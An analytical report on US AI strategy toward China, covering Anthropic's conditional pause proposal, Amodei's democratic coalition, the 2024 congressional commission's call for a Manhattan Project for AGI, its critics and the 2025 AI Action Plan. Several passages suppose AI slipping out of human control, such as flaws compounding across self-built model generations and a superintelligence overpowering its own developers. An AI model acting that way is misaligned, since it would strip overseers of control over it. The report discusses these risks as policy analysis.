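AI can now do some of the safety research itself, which is the best reply to the concern that five months may be too short to achieve anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on 4 June 2026, describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the problem Aschenbrenner had worked on at OpenAI. The experiment measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

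If results like that are typical, a few months of extra time are worth far more than they were in 2024. But the results may not be typical. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Many safety problems also lack a score that an agent can keep trying to raise.

Another objection is that nobody would use the lead to build carefully. Amodei partly agrees. In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democracies could slow down to address risks, given how much money AI makes. He compared it to stopping a freight train with your toe, and thought truly compelling evidence of danger would make it just barely possible. By January 2026 he was relying on the law to do what the companies would not, yet he also reported that American policymakers had largely rejected export controls and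 modest regulation, both of which the buffer needs. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing is unhelpful. Amodei writes that he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. His tone may not matter much to the buffer, since export controls work without Beijing's goodwill. It matters more to any plan that needs China to cooperate, such as the one Anthropic proposed within six months.

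### A coalition with rules for its own members

In June 2026, Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. As in the 2024 plan, its members would deny chips to adversaries, spread AI's benefits and gradually admit other countries. Under the 2026 version, they would also coordinate their safety rules and defend each other, and newcomers would have to meet the coalition's standards.

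To show the stakes, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic thinks the democracies can get a lead of only 12 to 24 months, so the comparison probably exaggerates the coalition's strength.

Amodei's new version of the coalition would limit its own members, which the 2024 version barely did. He now wants compulsory outside testing of the largest models, much as aviation authorities test aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block the release of any model that presented unacceptable risks. Members would coordinate these rules, which would apply whatever the size of their lead.

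This proposal has a gap because the power to block a model covers only its release. A company could still use a blocked model internally, where automated AI research takes place, to help build its successor. Amodei accepts that the rules may need to become stricter, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble the material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, but he does not say what the stricter rules would be.

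Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei suggests, for example, banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. This answers some of the readers who asked in 2024 what would keep the winners democratic. But he doesn't say who would judge whether members meet the standard, and he says each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition could hardly expel the United States, whose companies design the chips that everyone else needs.

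The same standard would make it very hard for China to join, because its government would have to give up surveillance that helps keep it in power. In January Amodei had raised, without quite adopting, the view that people cannot accept any autocracy once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders who read that would have reason to think the coalition wanted to remove them from power. Amodei replies that the coalition is worth building even if some countries never join, since it would leave democracies best placed to contain them. That is a reasonable case for a defensive coalition, but such a coalition does nothing to restrain AI development in the countries outside it.

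### A pause that others must match

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark discuss the prospect of recursive self-improvement. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark say this overstates the gain in productivity. They think fully automated development is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They fear that small flaws in one model might grow as each generation builds the next, until people lose control.

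They think slowing down would probably be good if it worked, but it could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. They therefore want the world to have the option of a pause and ways to check that everyone is observing it. If those existed, Anthropic expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

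This would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, which Favaro and Clark admit would be very hard. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and one that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have learned to verify other agreements, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they took decades to build the systems and trust. A single company could pause tomorrow, but they argue that this would accomplish much less because it would only change who was in front.

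Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to pause and predicted what Anthropic would do if others joined in, so Fortune (2026) went too far in reporting that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) focused more on the warning itself and noted that the company planned to raise it with lawmakers.

Several commentators questioned the company's motives. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and both Fortune and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the timing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in the post but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The suspicion is understandable, because the statement requires nothing of Anthropic until its competitors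 act, and a freeze would favour whichever company was ahead at the time. But a real pause would also interrupt the growth that investors were being asked to pay for. Anthropic's motives do not affect whether inspectors could verify a pause.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) focuses on whether a pause could work. He argues that nobody could enforce one without monitoring the whole chip supply chain, which would require help from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He also notes that Favaro and Clark's post never uses the word "China", though a global pause is impossible without Beijing. He believes China is interested in AI safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. Even so, he thinks a pause is worth attempting.

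Tracking chips may partly solve the problem of hidden training runs. Favaro and Clark expect compute to determine how fast AI advances once it can improve itself, and Amodei argued in 2025 that nobody could easily smuggle a million chips. Inspectors might therefore track large collections of chips instead of looking for software. They would still need to enter data centres in China and the United States and tell whether the chips there were training a new model or serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

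### Does restraint follow a lead, or do rivals have to match it?

A buffer would let democracies slow down because China is too far behind to overtake them, whereas a matched pause would let them slow down because China is slowing down too. In January, Amodei had called stopping untenable, partly because nobody could enforce an agreement, but in June his company proposed to work on how to enforce one. On a charitable reading, Anthropic wants the buffer for now and would prefer a verified pause if one became possible.

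A large lead could make a pause easier to arrange. Anthropic's condition applies to developers "at or near the frontier", without defining "near". If the best Chinese company were 18 months behind, it might not count as near, and American companies could then pause for about five months under American law without inspections in China. If the Chinese company were six months behind, it would have to take part. Even with a large initial lead, a pause longer than the buffer would need China's participation.

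But working for a large lead also makes a long pause harder to agree on. A Chinese company that stopped when it was 18 months behind would have to accept that gap until the pause ended. It would also have to admit inspectors acting for countries that were refusing to sell it chips. Beijing would probably ask for an end to the export controls in return. If the United States agreed, it would lose its means of rebuilding the lead if the pause collapsed. Anthropic does not say in any of these texts whether the controls would stay in place during a pause.

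The company also leaves open when restraint would begin. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that an agreement would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, but they do not propose answers. Kaplan's offer to work on shared measures of AI capability could help define the trigger. Amodei has not said what discovery should make democracies start using their buffer, or which official would give the order. Companies that wanted a matched pause would have to answer such questions before signing an agreement, whereas a government with a buffer could put them off until its lead was gone.

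## The 2024 congressional commission: a Manhattan Project for AGI

Aschenbrenner and Amodei each wanted a further step, such as a pause or an offer to rivals, once the lead in AI was secure. In November 2024, a month after Amodei's first essay, a commission that advises Congress recommended racing to AGI without saying what should follow.

The commission is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Congress created it in October 2000 to report on how the economic relationship between the two countries affected national security. That same month, President Clinton signed a law opening the way to normal trade with China. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the commission's 12 members. It holds hearings and publishes an annual report, but its advice is not binding.

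According to the letter that opens the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all 12 members voted to approve the report. They had held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses and received briefings, some classified. The report makes 32 recommendations "for congressional consideration". The members picked out ten as the most important, and the AGI programme is the first of these. The vote was on the report as a whole, so it doesn't show how strongly each member supported that recommendation.

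### What the Commission recommended

The Commission wants Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It names no sum, deadline or lead agency, but it asks for two specific tools.

The Commission proposed, among other measures, giving agencies the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government cannot be sure of its income three years later. Under a multiyear contract, an agency commits to purchases over several years and usually owes the company a payment if it cancels. The company can then borrow against the contract to buy chips and power.

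The other is a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government move its orders up a supplier's queue. Orders rated DO go ahead of ordinary commercial ones, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps DX for its most urgent programmes. In 2007 it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq. The rating brings no money, although the trade news site MeriTalk described it as a source of top funding. A DX rating would let the project take delivery of chips and electrical equipment before other customers, including American AI companies outside the project.

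The rating has less force abroad. The US government could make Nvidia serve the project first, but it could not order the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips to produce more.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that they had largely left the design to the executive branch. He described the original Manhattan Project as a set of contracts with industry, which is only partly true. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the Army owned it, and General Leslie Groves directed the whole effort. Aschenbrenner's government project would have someone in Groves's position and would merge the leading companies. The Commission's version could instead pay rival companies to go faster. The word "acquiring" suggests that the government would end up with the AGI, but the Commission does not say whether the government would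 own, rent or command it.

### The evidence about China

A recommendation to race needs some evidence about the other runner. The chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and its AI pages are about the industry in general rather than AGI. They describe a country that is catching up but is mostly behind:

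| Area | What the Commission reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese makers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Compute | The United States led; China aimed to raise its total by about half between 2023 and 2025 |
| Models | Industry insiders put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two; some analysts thought two Chinese models had reached GPT-4's level |
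| Top researchers | The share of the elite working in China rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022, while the American share fell from 65% to 57% |
| Armed forces | Of almost 2,000 military contracts awarded over eight months of 2020, 119 clearly involved AI |

The Chinese government aimed to lead in AI by 2030 and, the Commission reports, to work the technology into the wider economy. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and the head of one, Baidu, complained that this wasted computing power. Censors also made developers test their models on at least 20,000 questions to check that the answers were politically safe. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have pooled its scarce chips and relaxed the censorship. This is only weak evidence that China was not racing, because a country can also race through competing companies, as the United States does.

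The hearing that fed into the chapter took place on 1 February 2024. In the transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), Commissioner Jacob Helberg argues that "parity means the West is losing". He reasons that China has four times America's population, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy could be four times as large and its armed forces perhaps four times as strong. By this reasoning, America has to stay ahead in technology permanently. The argument is not specific to AGI. It also sets a very demanding standard, because on Helberg's figures a small technological lead would still leave China with the larger economy.

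The witnesses were more cautious. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, said there was little public information about the Chinese military fielding AI at scale and that its drones still relied heavily on human operators. He thought corruption, a shortage of trained staff and the Communist Party's need for tight control might hold the military back. Luong (2024), a research analyst at Georgetown University, testified on the investment and institutions behind China's commercial AI. The Commission also quotes a finding by her and two colleagues that most state-backed funds that direct money into strategic industries fall short of their goals.

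In public, commissioners talked more about the consequences of China winning than about what it was doing. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Kuiken as saying that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". He told Axios that Americans should expect to be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them.

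Intelligence agencies do miss things. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also surprised many people, although it showed what one Chinese company could do and did not reveal a state project. But Kuiken's argument would work equally well if China had no interest in AGI, since a lack of evidence could always mean that the surprise was still to come. The argument may justify more spying, research and preparation, but a crash programme that China can see needs stronger support, because it may prompt China to start a competing one.

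### Garrison Lovely's criticism

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, attacked the recommendation the day it came out. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, he called the evidence "threadbare". Helberg had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely searched the almost 800-page report and found AGI only in the passages recommending that America race to build it. He also pointed out that China's 2017 AI plan aimed for an industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, which was close to what market forecasters expected anyway. Lovely took this as a target for ordinary industrial growth.

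He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four. The Manhattan Project offers a closer parallel. Scientists urged Roosevelt to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. The American project continued after Allied investigators learned, by late 1944, that the German effort was far behind.

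Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The Commission refers to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and gives a definition of AGI that contradicts itself. These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text. They matter much less than the missing evidence, since the Commission could make them and still be right about China.

One reader replied similarly, adding that China had probably not been racing but might be deciding whether to start, partly by watching the United States. The reader also said that a plan published in 2017 was weak evidence of China's private intentions in 2024. Lovely agreed that the plan was a poor guide, but answered that if a commission devoted to China could not find evidence of a race, that failure was itself informative. It is informative up to a point, but the Commission also produces a classified annex,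 which might contain evidence. Still, Kuiken's advice not to wait for the intelligence agencies would be odd if they had already supplied proof.

The Commission could have used public evidence of China's interest in AGI. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas (2023) had testified to a House subcommittee about China's progress towards AGI. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as chatbots. By 2024 DeepSeek, a capable Chinese company, was trying to build AGI, and its founder said so openly. Neither the Politburo's statement nor DeepSeek's goal shows that the state had begun a crash programme of the kind the Commission wanted America to start.

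### Safety, arms control and what comes after

The Commission discusses AI safety mostly as a subject of diplomacy. It records that China attended the British AI safety summit in November 2023, supported an American-led United Nations resolution in March 2024 and sent officials to talks with the United States in Geneva that May. It contrasts these steps with China's reluctance to limit military AI, noting that China had not supported an American-led declaration on responsible military use or publicly answered an American call to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The complaint about nuclear weapons was out of date by publication. The Commission's research stopped on 11 October, and on 16 November, three days before the report appeared, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

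The chapter also relays a warning from experts in both countries that AI in military command systems could speed up a crisis by encouraging hasty decisions. Each side might also corrupt the data that the other's systems learn from. These dangers come from present-day AI that officers still control. The Commission does not discuss whether people could control AGI, what tests it should pass before use, or who could order a halt. It does not propose an agreement with China either. Stokes had advised the government to talk to Beijing about the risks of military AI, but the Commission was suspicious of such talks. It wrote elsewhere in the report that China used the promise of dialogue on narrow subjects to derail American competition.

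When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken said that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He added that people would have to confront risks along the way. His preference is relevant to who should control AGI, but it doesn't help if nobody can. Randall Schriver, by then the Commission's vice chair, did not think the Trump administration was "completely allergic" to regulation, but he was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

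The Commission answers this report's four questions only briefly. It wants the United States to reach AGI before China to avoid a lasting disadvantage, but it doesn't specify the size of the lead, so even one week would satisfy the wording. It proposes restraints only on China, through measures such as a task force to limit China's access to advanced technologies and its development of them. It names no event that would lead the United States to slow down and gives no official the job of deciding when it should. The race would end once the United States had acquired AGI, but the Commission's contradictory definition of AGI makes even that point hard to recognise.

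The United States would also have to decide what to do after building AGI first. The Manhattan Project gave the country a four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb. With a similar lead in AGI, the government could share the technology, use it to stop China from building its own, or wait for China to catch up, but the Commission recommends none of these options.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman responded to this kind of proposal soon after the Commission's report in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about superintelligence rather than AGI. Lovely disputes the evidence for a race, but Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that would justify one and argue that the same assumptions imply that racing would be extremely dangerous.

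They argue that the case for racing rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments will understand this and act rationally on it. But if Chinese leaders understand it, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and have a strong reason to sabotage or attack it before it succeeds. A system that could overpower China could also overpower its own developers if they failed to control it, and hurried developers are more likely to fail. Whoever commanded the system inside the United States could also overpower Congress and the courts. A race might therefore bring about a great-power war, a loss of control or the end of the American democracy it was supposed to protect.

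They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" and not the prisoner's dilemma that RAND's researchers described. Each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that it won't. The difference can be put in numbers. Let *R* be the value to the United States when both countries hold back, *T* when it races alone, *P* when both race and *S* when only China races. If *p* is the probability that China will hold back when America does, and America's choice does not change it, then holding back is better when

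*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

If racing alone is worse than mutual restraint (*T* < *R*), and racing is still better than letting China race alone (*P* > *S*), then *p* must be greater than (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

Some invented values show how much depends on *T*:

| Situation | *R* | *T* | *P* | *S* | Confidence in China needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
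| Racing is risky | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | More than 40% |
| Racing is very risky | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | More than 17% |
| A lone racer can win safely | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman think the first or second row describes the world, while a supporter of the Commission would choose the third. The two sides disagree about whether a country racing alone could build superintelligence, keep control of it and avoid an attack, which the Commission's report does not address.

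Their argument is strongest against people who expect AI to settle the contest between the two countries, as Aschenbrenner does. Kuiken's "perpetual strategic disadvantage" comes close to that view. The Commission's chapter makes the milder claim that a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power. If AGI turned out to be like stealth aircraft, which were worth a large programme but never threatened the other side's survival, China would have little reason to attack the project, and the United States could race without falling into the trap. But the United States would also have much less reason for a wartime effort, since it could recover later from coming second.

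The assumption that both governments understand the stakes may also be wrong. If Beijing did not believe in superintelligence, it would not feel threatened, and the United States might develop it without drawing attention. But a programme that Congress debates in public and names after the Manhattan Project would make Beijing more likely to take superintelligence seriously. Even the original project did not stay secret, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos reported on it.

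The paper is less convincing on how easy cooperation would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that the shared danger gives both governments a reason to agree and to let each other check. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, because a decisive advantage would also be an enormous reward for cheating. Who is right depends again on the risk to a country racing alone. A government would gain nothing by cheating if it expected to lose control of a secret superintelligence, but it might be tempted if it trusted its own engineers. For cooperation to work, officials in both capitals would have to believe in the danger, and inspectors would have to be good enough to assure each side that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman's case against a crash programme holds even if this is difficult, as long as there is a fair chance that China would hold back, because the United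 States would reduce that chance by starting such a programme.

### What became of the proposal

Congress has not created the programme. It did legislate on AGI in the defence bill that became law in December 2025, which required the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee was to study how AGI might develop, what rivals were doing and how the department should adopt and govern it. The Commission had skipped some of these questions a year earlier.

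The Commission did not renew its call for a Manhattan Project in its November 2025 report. Instead, it proposed a "Quantum First" goal for American leadership in quantum computing by 2030, and a single body to handle export controls and other economic weapons.

The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly concerned with factories. Companies need less compute to use open models, so Chinese manufacturers can use them widely even without the best chips, and in doing so collect industrial data that foreign competitors lack. The paper warns that China could build an advantage this way even if the United States succeeded in restricting the chips used for training. In 2024 the Commission had worried that open American models were helping Chinese developers catch up, whereas the 2026 paper is concerned with China's own open models. Reaching AGI first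 would do little by itself to get AI into American factories.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order put the Department of Energy in charge and directed it to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

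The order opens by describing a race for global technology dominance, but it does not mention AGI. The department can succeed without AGI, for example by finding a better battery material or designing a reactor faster. The Commission wanted the government to acquire a single, extremely general capability before China did, whereas the Genesis Mission applies AI to many separate problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed agreements to take part, but they continue to develop their frontier models as competitors. The order did not include the DX rating or the multiyear contracting authority that the Commission had asked for. It also provided no new money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

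## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the aim of dominance

The commission could only give advice. President Trump returned to office two months after its report appeared, and within six months he had made winning the race government policy. His officials mostly treated the lead as something to gain and keep rather than as a means to a later pause or bargain.

### From the January order to Paris

Trump set the aim of dominance in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), an executive order he signed on 23 January. The order makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. These goals are too broad for any president to say the country has reached them. The order names no rival, and it uses the word "safe" only in the title of President Biden's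 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already revoked.

Biden's order had required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Trump began by removing limits in order to get ahead, whereas Aschenbrenner would have the country accept limits once it was ahead.

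Vice President JD Vance presented the policy abroad on 11 February, at an AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the subject of a British summit in 2023. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argues that building power plants and chip factories will win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" will not. He also asks governments to be suspicious when a large company requests safety rules, because the rules may protect it from smaller competitors. It is fair to ask whether any company would gain from the rules it proposes, but a rule that benefits a company may still address a real danger.

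Vance did not reject safety altogether. The Daily Signal (2025) quotes him as saying that not all concerns about it "go out the window". But the United States declined to sign the summit's joint statement, which about 60 countries supported. NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe* reports that the White House gave no immediate explanation. The statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI and set no limits on frontier models, so signing it would have imposed little restraint. The refusal matters more as evidence of the administration's attitude to international rules, which Vance wanted to encourage AI rather than "strangle" it.

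In Paris, Vance promised that America would be the "partner of choice" for countries that wanted to use more AI, and that it would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". A government can easily do both by selling to friends and withholding from enemies, but the two promises came into conflict later, when officials began to argue that selling chips to China would strengthen America's position.

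### What counts as winning

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They divided the plan into three "pillars":

1. **Innovation.** The government would remove rules that hinder AI, encourage open models, fund research and get its own agencies and armed forces to use AI more. It would also steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws.
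2. **Infrastructure.** It would speed up permits for data centres, offer federal land for them, expand the electricity grid, support chip factories and train electricians and other workers.
3. **International diplomacy and security.** It would sell American AI to friendly countries, keep advanced chips from adversaries and test frontier models for dangers to national security.

Trump's phrase for the goal, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", leaves unclear what a country has to dominate. The introduction is more specific and predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The officials want American chips, models and applications to become the "gold standard" everywhere, and they want allies to build on them. In a press release about the plan, the White House (2025) quoted Rubio's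 hope that the world would continue "to run on American technology".

Winning therefore means having the best technology, having the most users and writing the rules, whereas for the congressional commission it meant reaching AGI first. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The White House thinks the obstacle to benefiting from AI is often slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models. It wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely the United States and its rivals use AI in national security. This approach is closer to the marathon that RAND's researchers described than to Aschenbrenner's sprint.

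A country can win by one of these measures and lose by another. Suppose American companies had models a full year ahead of all others, but most of the world's factories and ministries ran on free Chinese ones. The United States would have the lead Aschenbrenner wanted but not the largest ecosystem. The White House saw this danger and asked for leading American open models because they could become global standards. But Chinese companies can download open models too, so releasing better ones would win users but reduce the American lead in capability.

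The introduction compares competition in AI to the space race, which the United States won. The space race had a finish line, because President Kennedy had promised to land a man on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, but the aim to "achieve and maintain" dominance has no end point. The space race is also a poor precedent for postponing limits until one side has won. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing.

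### An alliance of customers

The third pillar is the most relevant to China. The White House says its purpose is to turn America's current advantage into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation.

Members would join mainly by buying American AI technology. Groups of American companies would propose complete packages, from chips and models to applications, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Government lenders and trade agencies would help to close the deals, which would have to meet American security requirements. On the day the plan came out, Trump issued the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which orders the programme to begin and describes worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and "governance models" as a way to secure continued dominance.

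The offer is open to "all countries willing to join", whether or not they are democracies, which makes this coalition very different from Amodei's. Two months earlier, Trump had announced large AI deals in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies. Such an alliance can grow faster than one limited to democracies, and it leaves China with fewer places to sell. But it cannot make democracy more secure, as Amodei intended, and it puts powerful chips in countries that also trade with China.

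The White House would also press allies to copy American export controls and not to "backfill", that is, sell China what American companies may not. If they refuse, it could impose "secondary tariffs" on them or use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. The White House prefers agreements among small groups of willing countries to relying only on treaty organisations.

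The administration is suspicious of international organisations in general. The plan lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, the internet-address body that Altman had suggested as a model for AI governance a year earlier. The administration believes that too many of their efforts promote burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or reflect lobbying by Chinese companies over standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence". The plan therefore covers competing with China inside these bodies but includes no proposal for diplomats to bring to China.

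### Chip controls and early warning

The plan's position on chips is close to Amodei's. It describes denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". The Commerce Department would work with intelligence officials to identify countries that smugglers move chips through, and would inspect buyers there more often. It would also begin to control exports of components for chip-making machines. American and allied rules already covered the main machines but left out many of the parts, so a Chinese company could buy those parts and try to build the machines itself.

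Officials would also explore location checks on the chips. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The White House wanted location checks to catch smugglers, but they could also help inspectors verify an agreement to limit computing power, if the United States and China ever made one. American calls for tracking features also caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the plan came out, China's internet regulator cited those calls when it summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in its chips.

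The plan assigns testing of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed in June. CAISI would work with developers to test whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models for hidden flaws and compare American and Chinese AI capabilities.

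The White House's reason for the tests implies that a lead can serve as a warning period, an idea that Aschenbrenner and Amodei do not emphasise. Because America is ahead, the White House writes, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will possess "in the near future". If an American model learns to break into a certain kind of system, and Chinese models trail by eight months, defenders have up to eight months to repair such systems before an adversary has the same tool. This benefit does not require anyone to pause development, but it does require the government to learn of the ability early, and theft could end the warning period immediately. The phrase "in the near future" also suggests that the officials expected a short lead, even though they spoke of unchallenged dominance.

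### Safety work and restraint in the plan

Safety takes up more of the plan than Vance's speech would suggest. These are the passages that involve safety work or some kind of limit, apart from the controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment:

| Subject | What the White House proposed | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| General vigilance | Prevent theft and misuse, and monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks" | The government, with no specific duty |
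| State laws | Leave states free to pass "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation | States, if they choose |
| Understanding and controlling models | A research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and a hackathon to test AI systems for weaknesses | Agencies and volunteers |
| Testing methods | Guidelines, test sites and meetings at least twice a year; regulators could use tests when applying existing law | Agencies |
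| Frontier models | Tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | CAISI and developers that agree |
| Foreign AI | Intelligence on foreign frontier projects; checks for backdoors and malign influence | Agencies |
| Security at AI companies | Help in guarding against hackers and disloyal insiders | Agencies and developers that agree |
| Data centres | Keep adversaries' technology out; set stricter standards for military and intelligence sites | Builders and agencies |
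| Cyber defence | A centre for sharing threats to critical infrastructure, and guidance for companies | Agencies; companies may take part |
| Reliability | Updated frameworks for responsible military AI and a standard for intelligence agencies | Agencies |
| Failures | Plans and response teams for AI incidents | Agencies; companies encouraged |
| Scientific data | Keep privacy and civil-liberties protections while building large datasets | Agencies |
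| Deepfakes | A voluntary benchmark for forensic tools and a possible standard for evidence | Agencies |
| Biological weapons | Order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and check customers | Institutions with federal research money |

Almost all of this work falls on the government. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, likewise classifies the plan as applying mainly to government rather than private companies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The firmest rule concerns biology, where the White House wants enforcement that does not rely on "voluntary attestation". It does not apply the same reasoning to frontier AI companies, whose tests would remain voluntary.

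The White House acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, a problem Amodei hoped to solve with a kind of brain scan. Its main concern is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan had made a similar case. Research on this problem may also help prevent a loss of control, but officials who fund it to speed up deployment will probably be less interested in results that call for delay.

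The plan states no consequences for the tests. If CAISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the plan does not say that anyone would delay its release. For open models, it leaves the decision about release to the developer. Yet the government would be gathering much of the information that a buffer like Amodei's requires, namely how dangerous American models are and how far Chinese models lag behind them, and would only need a rule for acting on it.

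### Silence and refusal

The plan does not propose negotiating with China about AI or present it as a possible party to an agreement. China appears instead as a builder of power plants, a source of censored models and an influence to counter. The plan also does not define an end to the race or describe a later stage in which the United States would accept limits.

The officials neither propose nor reject a treaty, a pause or a slowdown at some dangerous moment, and this silence is weaker than a refusal. They do clearly refuse some things, including "onerous" regulation at home and burdensome international codes. Rubio also called winning the race "non-negotiable", although a government can insist on winning and still negotiate about safety. The closest they come to describing a later stage is half a sentence in which the White House calls AI too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this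 early stage". This suggests that a later stage might be different, but nobody says when it would begin or what would change.

The plan may not discuss the end of the race because it lists tasks for "near-term execution", but Biden's 2024 memorandum was also a list of tasks, and it asked the State Department for a strategy on international norms that covered dealings with competitors. Trump's officials could have asked for a similar strategy, and it seems likely that they did not want one.

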